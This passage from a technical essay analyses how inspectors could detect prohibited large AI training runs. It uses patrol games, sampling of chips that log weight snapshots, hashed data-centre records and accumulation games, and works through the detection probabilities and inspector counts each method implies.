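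*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern and Katsikas, 2018) was the first attempt to model this problem. In the game, the attacker waits at a chosen node, sees the patroller only when the patroller is there, and strikes after the patroller has been away for a chosen number of periods. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when New York put a uniformed policeman on every subway train. At first he walked from car 1 to car 10 and back. A mugger in an end car who waited for him to leave had 17 periods before the policeman returned.

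Shuffling the order of the sites before each round would not solve the problem, because a site visited early in a round is still safe from inspection until the next round begins. Real inspectorates may have a milder form of this weakness. The OPCW's selection formula includes the time since a plant's last inspection, which presumably makes a plant less likely to be inspected again soon after a visit.

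The inspector can instead choose afresh each time, giving all 40 sites the same chance at every visit, including the site that inspectors have just left. Each visit misses the run with probability 39/40. The chance that at least one of ten visits finds it is

1 − (39/40)^10 = 22.4%

This figure holds even against a government that knows every place the inspectors have been, because past draws carry no information about future ones. It is 2.6 percentage points lower than the tour's because ten independent draws sometimes pick the same site twice.

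The published models give nearly the same result. Alpern and Katsikas find that on a complete graph, the best patroller without a memory moves to a random different node in every period and stops the attack with probability

1 − ((n − 2)/(n − 1))^(m − 1)

With n = 40 and m = 10 this is 20.8%, a little lower than 22.4% because the attacker waits until the patroller is elsewhere, which leaves only nine chances to catch the run. In a follow-up with the same title, *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019), the patroller returns to a base after each visit. Going out and coming back each take one period, so the patroller makes ten visits during a run that lasts 21 of these shorter periods. The paper's formula for this case gives 22.4%.

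Being able to travel directly between any two sites is valuable to a patroller when the evader is watching. With five sites and an attack that lasts four periods, an unseen patroller stops 80% of attacks whether the sites form a ring or a complete graph, in which every site is linked to every other. A visible patroller with no memory stops 58% on the complete graph but only 38% on the ring, where the next stop is always one of two neighbours.

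Regular dates give the evader one small advantage. If visits are exactly half a month apart, a run slightly shorter than five months can begin just after one visit and end just before another. Only nine visits then fall within the run, and the chance of detection drops to 20.4%. The inspector can prevent this by making the dates random as well. With completely random dates that average two a month, the chance of detecting a five-month run is 22.1%, and finishing a day early barely changes it.

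### Getting the 25% back

A more careful schedule can recover the loss. Lin (2019), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, studies patrollers who circle a fence while an attacker watches them pass and picks the moment to strike. He proves that visible patrollers can do as well as invisible ones. In his model, the budget fixes the average number of patrols that pass during an attack. Catching an attacker twice is no better than catching him once, so that number should vary as little as possible from one attack to the next. If the average is 3.2, every attack should meet three patrols, and a fourth with probability 20%.

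In the 40-site example, a five-month run meets 0.25 visits on average. The best the inspector can do is to make this one visit with probability 25% and none otherwise. The following schedule does so:

1. Divide the calendar into blocks of five months, with ten visit dates in each.
2. Assign each site permanently to one of the ten dates, so that four sites share each date.
3. On each date, draw one of its four sites at random, without regard to earlier draws.

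A five-month run at any site includes that site's date once, and the chance of a visit on that date is 1/4, whatever the evader has seen. The schedule works because the inspector follows a calendar instead of deciding afresh at each visit. Memory can help a random patrol in other settings too. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022) gives an example in which a robot guards two targets of different importance and passes through a junction between them. The robot protects them better if it remembers which target it has come from and randomises only after leaving a particular one.

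The weakness of the block schedule is that it depends on the length of the run. If the run takes a day less than five months, an evader who knows the site's inspection date can start just after one inspection and finish just before the next, with no chance of detection. Lin therefore advises planning for the shortest possible attack. But a schedule built for 4.5 months guarantees only about a 22.5% chance of detection, which is no real improvement on choosing afresh each time. The block schedule therefore seems a poor choice, because the evader knows the length of the run much better than the inspector does.

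| Schedule | Five-month run, evader sees nothing | Five-month run, evader sees visits | Slightly shorter run, evader sees visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tour, random start | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh random site on regular dates | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Five-month blocks | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas found that being visible can hurt the patroller a great deal, whereas Lin found that it need not hurt at all. The results are compatible because Lin's patroller can follow a timetable, while those in the uniformed-patroller papers know only their current location.

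Inspectorates should also be careful about promising a fixed number of visits to any one site, because an evader who has counted most of them knows that few remain. Lin shows that this advantage is small if the planning period is very long compared with an attack, as with ten-minute attacks and a twelve-hour working day. Training runs last too long for this result to be very reassuring. With an average of 0.25 visits per run, his lower bound on detection is 17.6% if the planning period is 100 times as long as the run and the evader can watch for a tenth of it. The bound falls to 7.7% if the period is 16 times as long as the run, which would be almost seven years here, and the evader can watch for a quarter of it. Choosing sites afresh avoids the problem because it doesn't fix the number of visits to each site.

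### Runs that can move

So far the evader has used what it sees only to decide when to start a run, but it might also move one that is already under way. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) studies a hider who sees the first part of the seeker's route and may then, for a penalty, move a treasure once to a place the seeker has not yet visited. The seeker tries to minimise the distance it travels before finding the treasure.

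In an example with six locations, the hider sees the seeker's first stop and can then move, with a penalty equal to one unit of distance. This option raises the value of the game from 8.0 to 10.8 if the seeker sticks to the original route. The hider gains less if the penalty is larger or the information comes later, and above a certain penalty, moving never helps. A seeker who expects the move does better. With three locations, the value falls from 3.6 to 2.9 if the seeker can adapt. That is below the 3.3 for a game without moves, because this seeker can also change the rest of the route.

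These figures are distances and can't be converted into chances of detection, but the same reasoning applies to inspections. On a fixed tour, the safest place for a run is a site that inspectors have just left. (The 2026 model doesn't allow the hider to return to places already searched.) The block schedule has the same flaw, because a five-month run can be moved before its site's inspection date to a site whose date has passed, and one such move is enough to reduce its chance of detection to zero.

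If the inspector picks a site uniformly at random each time, regardless of past visits, every site is equally likely to be next and the evader gains nothing by moving. This holds only if the evader cannot move after learning which site was picked. Inspectors might give a few hours' or days' notice, while moving 1,500 H100-equivalents and setting them up again would probably take much longer. Fresh random choice therefore looks like the best default when evaders can see inspectors' visits, although it is slightly less effective against an evader who cannot see them.

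### Evidence that outlasts the run

All these figures assume that the evidence disappears on the day the run ends. If records survive for another six months, perhaps in the chips themselves (a possibility described in the next section), the detection window grows from five months to eleven and includes 22 visits instead of ten. The chance of detection rises to 22/40, or 55%, for the tour and to 1 − (39/40)^22, or 43%, for fresh random choice.

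| When inspectors find the evidence | Tour, evader sees nothing | Fresh random site |
|---|---|---|
| During the five-month run | 25.0% | 22.4% |
| In the six months afterwards | 30.0% | 20.3% |
| Total | 55.0% | 42.7% |

Lasting evidence does not change the top row. A visit during the run can stop it, on average about halfway through, before the evader has the finished model. A visit afterwards can prove a violation and justify a penalty, but by then the model exists and the evader may have copied or used it. An inspectorate that promised its members "a 55% chance of detection" would be adding together two outcomes that they may value very differently. If the ban is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, only the top row counts directly, and detection afterwards helps only as far as the threat of punishment deters evaders.

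Old evidence may also be harder to find than a run in progress. If an inspection in the six months after a run detects it only half the time, the total chance of detection falls to 40% for the tour and 33% for fresh random choice.

Lasting evidence makes moving a bad idea for the evader. Suppose the inspector chooses sites afresh and the evader moves the run after two and a half months, leaving evidence that lasts six months. For those six months, a look would succeed at two sites instead of one, which raises the total chance of detection from 43% to 58%.

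A fixed tour also becomes better than fresh random choice if evidence lasts long enough. With 15 months of evidence, the detection window is 20 months, as long as the whole tour, so the inspector is certain to reach the site in time even if the evader sees the visits. Fresh random choice would find the evidence only 64% of the time, because some sites would go 20 months without a visit. With six months of evidence, however, an evader who starts just after a visit would still escape detection under a fixed tour. An inspectorate would therefore need to know how long its evidence lasts before choosing a schedule.

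### Short runs on many chips

The evader can shorten the detection window by spreading the run over more chips. The next table shows the effect for a run of 10^25 FLOP at half of peak speed. There are again 40 sites, and the inspector chooses both sites and dates at random, averaging two visits a month.

| Hardware | Length of run | Detection during the run | Detection if evidence lasts six months |
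|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 234 days | 32% | 50% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 23 days | 3.8% | 29% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2.3 days | 0.4% | 26% |

If a run leaves no lasting evidence, occasional visits have almost no chance of catching the faster runs. Visit dates must be random, because the whole 2.3-day run would fit between visits made only on the 1st and 15th of each month.

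Being visible also makes a patroller lose more of its effectiveness when runs are short. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas solve the case where an attack lasts only as long as one trip out from the base and back, which is half a month in this example. With 40 sites, an unseen patroller would stop 2.5% of attacks, and a visible one with no memory stops 0.6%. The attacker waits until the second period after the patroller has left, when the patroller has often gone to another site and cannot return in time. Even to stop 0.6%, the patroller has to stay at base on about half the occasions when it could set out, so that the attacker cannot be sure where it is.

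Shortening a run requires more chips. At the 2025 prices cited earlier, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million and 100,000 cost about $3.1 billion. An evader who has to buy the chips must therefore choose between spending more and being exposed for longer. But a large AI developer, or a government with access to one, may already have them. A short run would then cost little extra, so it would be a mistake to plan inspections around five-month runs.

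If evidence of a run lasts six months after it ends, inspectors have at least six months to detect it, even if the run took only hours. The last column of the table therefore never falls below 26%. For the 23-day run, doubling visits to four a month would raise the chance of detection from 3.8% to 7.4%. If evidence instead lasted a month after the run, the chance would rise from 3.8% to 8.5% with no extra visits.

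Better algorithms also shorten runs. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling threefold each year, a run that takes five months today will take about seven weeks on the same chips next year. The chance of catching it in progress would then drop from 22% to 8%. If evidence lasts for six months after the run, the total chance of detection would drop from about 43% to 32%.

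## How many chips to examine: sampling a declared stock

An evader who spreads a run over more chips finishes sooner, so inspectors who visit sites are less likely to catch the run in progress. But the run also leaves traces on more chips, which inspectors can exploit if they have a register of chips and may examine any chip on it. In this section, the declared stock (all registered chips) replaces the site list, and a look means examining one chip. A later section covers undeclared chips.

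### Chips that log what they train

The idea comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights (its parameters) among many chips, and each chip in the run holds an up-to-date piece of the model. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in control software pauses the chip at random moments and copies this piece. The owner stores the copy, called a weight snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. The timing follows a mixed strategy, meaning it is random, because an owner who could predict the moments could prepare for them.

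For each hash, the owner must supply a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check that the transcript leads to the logged weights. They also learn from the transcript how large the run was.

To examine a chip, the inspector compares its serial number with the register, checks its logged hashes against the owner's reports, and looks for signs of physical tampering. One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose the whole run.

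### Deriving the sample size

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips that inspectors must examine. The last column of this table lists the inputs for one of his examples, a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP somewhere in a stock of ten million chips.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Chips in the declared stock | 10 million |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| a | FLOP one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
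| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| T_m | Monitoring period, the time covered by one batch of samples | 30 days |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Probability of detection the inspectors want | 90% |

The derivation takes six steps:

1. One chip performs aT FLOP during the run, so the run needs H ÷ (aT) chips. In the example this is 4,027 chips.
2. Those chips make up a share H ÷ (aTC) of the stock, here 0.040%.
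3. If snapshots come at random, a chip goes a whole monitoring period without one with probability e^(−f × T_m). Here that is e^(−3), or 5%, so 95% of the chips in the run hold evidence.
4. A chip drawn at random therefore exposes the run with probability q = H ÷ (aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)). Here q is 0.038%, or about one in 2,600.
5. The probability that n draws all miss is (1 − q)^n. The inspectors want this to be no more than 1 − p, which requires n to be at least log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q). Here n is 6,016.
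6. The draws are spread over the T ÷ T_m monitoring periods of the run, so the number of chips to examine in each period is

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q) × T_m ÷ T

In the example, s is 495 chips a month. Shavit's table gives 6,020 samples a year, which agrees with step 5 after rounding.

When q is small, log(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, and the formula reduces to something easier to remember. With Shavit's values for p, f and T_m,

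samples per year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP the whole stock could perform in a year) ÷ H

The ten million chips could complete about 2,480 such runs in a year, and the inspectors need 2.4 samples for each. The length of the run has almost no effect on the number of samples needed. If the same run took 30 days on twelve times as many chips, the full formula would give 6,003 samples a year instead of 6,016.

Step 3 shows that the number of samples needed depends heavily on snapshot frequency. For a month-long run, one snapshot every 100 days would leave evidence on only 26% of the chips, and inspectors would need 3.7 times as many samples as at the frequency Shavit proposes. Doubling Shavit's frequency would reduce the number of samples by only about 5%, and each extra snapshot would interrupt the training.

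### The numbers for a larger stock

The next table applies the formula to a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents and keeps Shavit's other inputs. He expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, or four to five per working day, especially if owners send the chips to a central location.

| Size of run | Chips needed for a one-year run | Samples a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
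| 10^26 FLOP | 3,171 | 15,400 | 15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 317 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 1.54 million | 1,544 |

The inspections in the first two rows look feasible. Shavit reached a similar conclusion for 10^25 FLOP, with a projected stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He estimated that 232 inspectors would be needed, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The third row uses the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Enforcing it this way would take more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA had.

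Two of Shavit's assumptions affect these figures. He assumes that every chip works at full speed. At half of peak speed, a run occupies twice as many chip-days, so the inspectors need half as many samples. Snapshots from the first H FLOP don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the legal limit, so the 90% applies only to runs that reach 2H. To catch runs of H FLOP equally often, the rule would have to set its limit at H/2, which doubles the samples. If real runs achieve half of peak speed, the two corrections cancel out.

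The figure of 20.2 million for the stock is probably too low by now. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the chips sold so far had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. It also reported that the stock tripled during 2025, and its *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock was 15 million at the end of 2025, about 10 million of that was sold during the year, and at that growth rate another 25 million would be sold in 2026. A stock of roughly 40 million would double every number of samples and inspectors in the table.

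The H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Shavit uses the 16-bit speed. The two measures agree for any chip whose 8-bit and 16-bit speeds have the same ratio as the H100's. A chip can also count as more or less than one H100-equivalent. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI counts as two million H100-equivalents. This doesn't affect the number of samples, because the formula depends only on a × C, the speed of the whole stock. If every chip were 2.5 times as fast, the stock and the run would each contain 40% as many chips for the same total speed, and the number of samples would stay the same.

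Growth is the bigger problem. Suppose the stock's computing power rises 2.5-fold in a year while the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold, as in the trend cited earlier. Inspectors would need 7.5 times as many samples to catch a run that produces the same capability, and the 154 inspectors for a run of 10^25 FLOP would become almost 1,200. Shavit replies that the most worrying runs may be those at the frontier, which also grow. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run of that size in a stock of 20.2 million takes about 3,100 samples a year. This is reassuring only if the danger stays at the frontier.

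### Faster runs are easier to find

Shavit also finds that an evader barely lowers the risk of detection by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors draw more batches while the run lasts. Even making the run 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5% of its original value.

Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips. The table shows this for a run of 10^25 FLOP at half of peak speed, with 15,400 samples a year from a stock of 20.2 million chips. For the two shorter runs, the inspectors draw one monthly batch after the run has ended.

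| Hardware | Length of run | Chips holding a snapshot | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 234 days | Nearly all 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 23 days | 9,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2.3 days | 21,000 | 73% |

With two site visits a month and evidence that lasts six months, the chance of detecting the same three runs fell from 50% to 26%. No single run length is best for an evader against both kinds of inspection. However, sampling chips will usually expose a short run only after it has finished.

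### When a uniform draw is the right strategy

Shavit draws every chip with the same probability. If chips are interchangeable, this is the best the inspector can do, for the same reason as in the game with identical sites. Suppose a stock has 1,000 chips, a run occupies ten of them, and inspectors examine 100 chips drawn uniformly. The chance of detection is 65%, compared with 10% for a run on a single chip, because the run escapes only if none of its ten chips is drawn. If the evader picks the ten chips at random, no inspector who examines 100 chips can do better than 65%.

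The argument fails if the evader has a reason to prefer some chips, such as their speed. Suppose half of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents are H100s and the other half are chips 2.5 times as fast. A run on the fast chips needs fewer chips, so a uniform draw of 15,400 chips finds a run of 10^26 FLOP only 73% of the time. Drawing each chip with a probability proportional to its speed brings this back to 90%. The inspector should also examine chips more often if they are harder to check, as with the hard sites earlier.

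Exempt chips are a more serious problem. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until inspectors can reliably tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Many chips sold before 2023 also lack the necessary security features. A run on such chips has no chance of being detected, so a capable evader would use only them. At full speed, 317 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year. The number of exempt chips available to any one evader would therefore have to stay well below that.

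Splitting a run among several owners also makes it harder to detect. Suppose ten companies each own two million H100-equivalents. Inspectors need about 1,540 samples a year at one company to have a 90% chance of catching a 10^26 FLOP run carried out entirely there. If a government makes all ten companies share the run equally, the same audit of one company has only a 21% chance of finding it. Auditing all ten at the same rate restores the 90% chance but takes ten times as many samples. Shavit therefore suggests that an international inspectorate treat all owners as one.

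Examining many chips at a few sites saves travel but limits the chance of detection. If the run is at one of 40 equal sites and inspectors visit ten of them, that chance cannot exceed 25%, however many chips they examine at each. Drawing the sample from the whole register avoids this limit, but inspectors then have to visit almost every site. Shavit instead proposes moving the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, since they usually sit in servers that staff can easily remove.

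### What exists so far

No chip on the market appears to log weight snapshots the way Shavit described. Checking transcripts was also an open problem when he wrote, and researchers had already found ways to fool the best-known method.

Recent work has turned to equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, gives two reasons: new chips take years to arrive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that a complex chip contains no hidden changes. Nuclear arms controllers worked on that problem for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

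Several parts of such a system have passed first tests. Cankaya showed on a model with four billion parameters that a verifier can repeat an AI model's calculations bit for bit. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that uses power, memory and temperature data to classify whether a machine is training a model or running one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a simpler signal, the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. These demonstrations used small models or single machines, and none is a working inspection system.

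### Sampling records instead of chips

The 2026 designs keep Shavit's random draw but apply it to records of what the chips have done. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. Checks would then work roughly as follows:

1. The owner stores the data, and the inspector receives only the hashes.
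2. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. Missing data counts as a failed check.
4. Computers that the two sides have built separately repeat the calculation and compare the result with the record.
5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The inspector thus never sees the owner's models or customer data. The hashes remain valid, so the inspector can also re-examine old records with better software.

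According to Cankaya, if a share x of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, n checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. He points out that the number of checks needed does not grow with the amount of hardware.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the stock if the inspector is looking for a fixed share of the chips, but it grows with the stock if the inspector is looking for a run of fixed size. In a data centre with 200,000 H100s, 0.1% is 200 chips, which at full speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two months. In a stock of 20.2 million, 0.1% is 20,200 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time. To find a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP in that stock with a probability of 90%,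 the inspector needs about 14,700 checks. Shavit's scheme has almost the same number of chips because the sampling problem is the same.

Records have the advantage that machines can check them. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that confirms the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed the chip could complete about 39,000 proofs a year, as many checks as 39 of Shavit's inspectors. Cankaya calculates that a data centre with 200,000 chips could make about 11,000 checks a day by setting aside 100 of them for proofs. A day without a failed check would give 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance,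 if the computation needed grows as it did in the tests.

These figures cover the use of finished models, not training, and assume complete records. The proposed device records only what crosses the boundary of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it would prevent the removal of a hidden run's results but would not directly prevent the run itself, and they leave physical security to others. The June 2026 version of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, even with the device, a very large data centre could in the worst case leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. So far the device exists only as a simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single network link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion.

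### Evaders who cannot afford to be caught

Shavit and Cankaya both assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, someone who will break the rules only if they can still appear to comply. Policing such an evader takes much less inspection than policing one who does not mind exposure, because the inspector needs to find only one violation. If a project involves 1,000 separate violations, a random check of 0.5% of all activity will find at least one with a probability of 99.3%. To prevent all 1,000, the inspector would have to check every one.

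Sampling suits large training runs because they leave many pieces of evidence. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP generates about 116,000 weight snapshots, and any snapshot taken after the run passes the legal limit could expose it. If an evader needed only one violation, a 0.5% sample would miss it 99.5% of the time.

The 99.3% figure also assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the evader. Cankaya notes that a state could secretly test ways around the checks on a copy of the equipment. If it found one that worked every time, more checks of the same kind would not raise the chance of catching it. He proposes using several different kinds of check, so that the evader has to defeat all of them at every attempt.

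A government that plans to leave the agreement as soon as its model is ready may accept being caught near the end of the training run. In that case, sampling is useful mainly for warning the other parties, and the warning has to come while they still have time to respond.

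## One large site or many small ones

The site games so far have put each run in one place, but a developer can also spread a run over several sites. The chip-sampling figures suggest this should help the inspector, because a run on more chips left evidence in more places. The actual effect depends on how easily inspectors recognise a small site and whether finding one site exposes the others. The general results below come from combinatorics and accumulation games, a branch of search theory. The numbers of sites and looks are invented.

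### When one find exposes everything

Suppose a run occupies r of n sites and the inspector looks at k of them. Assume that a look at an occupied site always succeeds and that one success exposes the whole run. The run then escapes only if all k looks land on the n − r empty sites. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The inspector could visit C(n, k) different sets of sites, and C(n − r, k) of them miss the run, so

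probability of detection = 1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

With 40 sites and four inspections, there are 91,390 possible sets of four sites to inspect. If the run is at one site, 82,251 of these sets miss it, and the chance of detection is 10%. If the run is spread across five sites, 52,360 sets miss all five, and the chance rises to 43%.

As with the chip samples, both sides do best by choosing at random, but giving each site the same chance of a visit is no longer enough. In the circular method described earlier, the inspector starts at a random site and visits the next ones clockwise, so each of the 40 sites has a 10% chance of a visit. But an evader who knows the order can use five neighbouring sites, and then only eight of the 40 starting points lead to detection. The chance of detection is 20%, compared with 43% when every set of four sites is equally likely to be visited. An inspector who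 suspects that runs may be spread out should therefore make every set equally likely.

The same effect holds for visits over a longer period. In the earlier schedule, ten visits, each to a freshly drawn site, had a 22% chance of catching a five-month run at one of 40 sites. If the run occupies five sites throughout, the chance rises to 74%.

### When small sites are harder to recognise

A smaller installation may be harder to tell apart from ordinary computing, both for inspectors on site and from a distance (which the next section covers). Suppose a look at the full-sized site always succeeds, but a look at a site one-fifth the size succeeds only 10% of the time. Four looks cover an average of 4 × 5/40 = 0.5 small sites, so the chance of detection is about 0.5 × 10% = 5%, half the 10% chance for a single large site.

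The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let α_1 be the detection probability of a look at the full-sized site, and α_r that of a look at a site with 1/r of the hardware. The average number of successful looks is k × α_1 ÷ n for the single site and k × r × α_r ÷ n for the split run. As long as these averages are well below one, they are almost equal to the chance of detection. Splitting therefore helps the evader if

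α_r < α_1 ÷ r

Splitting helps the evader when the probability that a look detects a site falls more than proportionally with the site's size. The table shows the chance of detection with 40 sites and four looks, where α = 1 at the full-sized site.

| Sites used | α stays the same | α falls in proportion to size | α falls with the square of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
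| 5 | 43% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 70% | 9.7% | 1.0% |

When α falls in proportion to size, splitting makes almost no difference. The evader gains slightly because inspectors sometimes find the same run twice, which is no better than finding it once. This advantage grows with the inspection budget. With 20 looks, the chance of detection is 50% for a run at one site and 41% for a run split among five sites with α = 0.2.

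Splitting can also lengthen the site list, because a small installation fits into more buildings than a large one. If 200 places could hold a fifth-sized site, four looks would detect the split run 9.7% of the time even if α were 1 everywhere. The rise from 10% to 43% therefore depends on two assumptions that favour the inspector: small sites are as easy to recognise as large ones, and they could be in no more places than large ones could.

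### When the rest of the run survives

An inspector who finds one site may learn nothing about where the others are. The discovery still proves a violation, which is enough if the evader must avoid exposure. But an evader who no longer cares about exposure can keep training on the remaining hardware.

Accumulation games describe this situation. William Ruckle introduced them and developed them with Kensaku Kikuta. Their examples include a terrorist group stockpiling material while the police make a limited number of searches. Liu (2026) gives the simplest version in *On Ruckle's conjecture for one-stage accumulation games*. The evader needs 1 unit of stock and divides h units among n sites. The inspector picks k sites and confiscates everything there. The evader wins if at least 1 unit remains at the other sites.

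If there are five sites and three inspections, two sites go uninspected, and each of the ten possible pairs is equally likely to be missed. The evader wants as many pairs as possible that hold a total of at least 1 across their two sites.

- If h is at least 1 but less than 2, the evader should put everything at one site. Four of the ten pairs contain that site, so the evader wins 40% of the time. No plan does better, because two pairs with no site in common cannot both hold 1, and at most four pairs can all overlap with one another.
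- If h is at least 2 but less than 2.5, the evader should put 1 at each of two sites. Seven of the ten pairs contain at least one of them, so the evader wins 70% of the time. Winning with eight pairs is impossible. Any eight pairs include five that form a ring through all the sites, and adding up those five counts every site twice, so 2h would have to be at least 5.
- If h is 2.5 or more, the evader can put half a unit at every site and always wins.

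*Caching and Accumulation Games* (Zólomv, Jánosik and colleagues, 2023) solves a mirror image of this example and also gets 70%. It states this result for stocks corresponding to anything between 1.5 and 2.5, but the argument about overlapping pairs rules out 70% below 2.

The case of 40 sites and four looks also has an exact solution, which adapts a proof by András Imolay that Zólomv and colleagues present. The inspector sorts the sites at random into ten groups of four and inspects one group at random. If the run could survive the loss of any one group, each group would hold at most h − 1. The whole stock, h, would then be at most 10 × (h − 1), so h would have to be at least 10/9. If h is smaller, losing at least one of the ten groups would stop the run, so the inspector has at least a 10% chance of stopping it. The evader can keep that chance at 10% by putting the whole stock at one site.

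Once h reaches 10/9, meaning the evader has about 11% more hardware than the run needs, the evader can spread the stock evenly over all 40 sites. Four inspections then remove a tenth of it, which leaves enough for the run. The extra hardware therefore lowers the inspector's chance of stopping the run from 10% to zero.

The next table compares several ways of dividing a stock of 10/9 equally among randomly chosen sites. It assumes that α is 1 and that the evader can keep using all the hardware the inspectors miss.

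| Sites used | Inspectors find at least one site | Inspectors stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% |
| 10 | 70% | 26% |
| 20 | 95% | 30% |
| 40 | 100% | 0% |

An evader who must avoid exposure does best to use one site, while one who only needs to finish the run does best to use all 40. An inspectorate should therefore decide whether its job is to give warning of the run or to prevent it, and then work out how many looks it needs. The right-hand column is too pessimistic if finding one site allows the inspectorate to order more looks, as it presumably would under most treaties.

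### What is known about these games

In each of these examples, the evader does best by putting equal amounts at some sites and nothing at the rest. Ruckle conjectured that some plan of this kind is always among the best. Alpern, Fokkink and Kikuta (2010), in *On Ruckle's conjecture on accumulation games*, proved this for several cases, including all games with at most seven sites and all games with two looks. Zólomv and colleagues give a short proof for games in which the number of sites is a multiple of the number of looks.

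The most useful open case for an inspectorate that can make few visits is when it can reach at most a quarter of the sites. Zólomv and colleagues show that, in this case, Ruckle's conjecture would follow from a conjecture by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi. If Ruckle's conjecture holds here, the evader only needs to consider putting everything at one site or spreading it evenly across all of them.

The newest results concern the opposite extreme, where inspectors search almost every site. Liu compares the unsearched sites with sites drawn independently, which allows repeats. The two calculations differ by at most the chance of a repeat, which is tiny when only a few of very many sites go unsearched. With 1,000 sites and only three unsearched, the better of two simple plans comes within one percentage point of the evader's best result. One plan puts 1 unit of the stock at each of as many sites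 as possible, and the other puts about a third of a unit at each of roughly three times as many sites.

For larger numbers of unsearched sites, Liu's bounds depended on a formula in probability theory that mathematicians had only partly proved. Chi, Sun and Wang proved it in full in October 2026 (*A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings*, 2026), so the bounds now apply whatever the size of the stock. They don't help an inspectorate that can visit four sites out of 40, because the margin of error there is more than 100 percentage points. Liu's method also estimates the evader's chance of winning without proving that an equal division is exactly optimal, so Ruckle's conjecture remains open in general.

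Caching games are harder for the inspector, who has to find everything. In *The solution to an open problem for a caching game*, Csóka and Lidbetter (2015) study a version in which a hider buries objects in holes and can dig to a total depth of 1. The searcher can dig to a larger total depth and wins only by finding all the objects. Depth represents effort, so the searcher has to choose between checking a few places thoroughly and checking many superficially.

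Their smallest example has two objects, two holes and a searcher who can dig at least 1 but less than 1.5. The hider picks at random among three plans: one object in each hole, both in the first hole, or both in the second. Objects in separate holes are each halfway down, while objects in the same hole are halfway down and at the bottom. After finding an object halfway down, the searcher cannot dig far enough to check both places where the other might be, and so wins at most a third of the time. The searcher can also guarantee a third by guessing whether the objects are apart, both in the first hole or both in the second, since checking any one guess requires digging at most 1 in total.

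With a budget between 1.5 and 2, the searcher's chance rises to 50%. For two objects in four holes, the chance rises in nine uneven steps, from 10% with a budget of 1 to 75% with a budget of 3. Increasing the budget from just under 2 to exactly 2 raises the chance from 25% to 40%, while increasing it from 2.5 to 2.9 adds nothing.

Zólomv and colleagues analyse a version with rounds of looks, which is easier to apply to inspections. In each round, the inspector looks at k sites and must find at least one of d hidden objects, which the evader then hands over. The inspector wins by finding all d. The evader can place the objects in C(n + d − 1, d) different ways, counting those with several objects at one site, and picks among them at random. Each round has at most k possible finds, so a search plan can succeed against at most k^d placements. The inspector's chance is therefore at most

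k^d ÷ C(n + d − 1, d)

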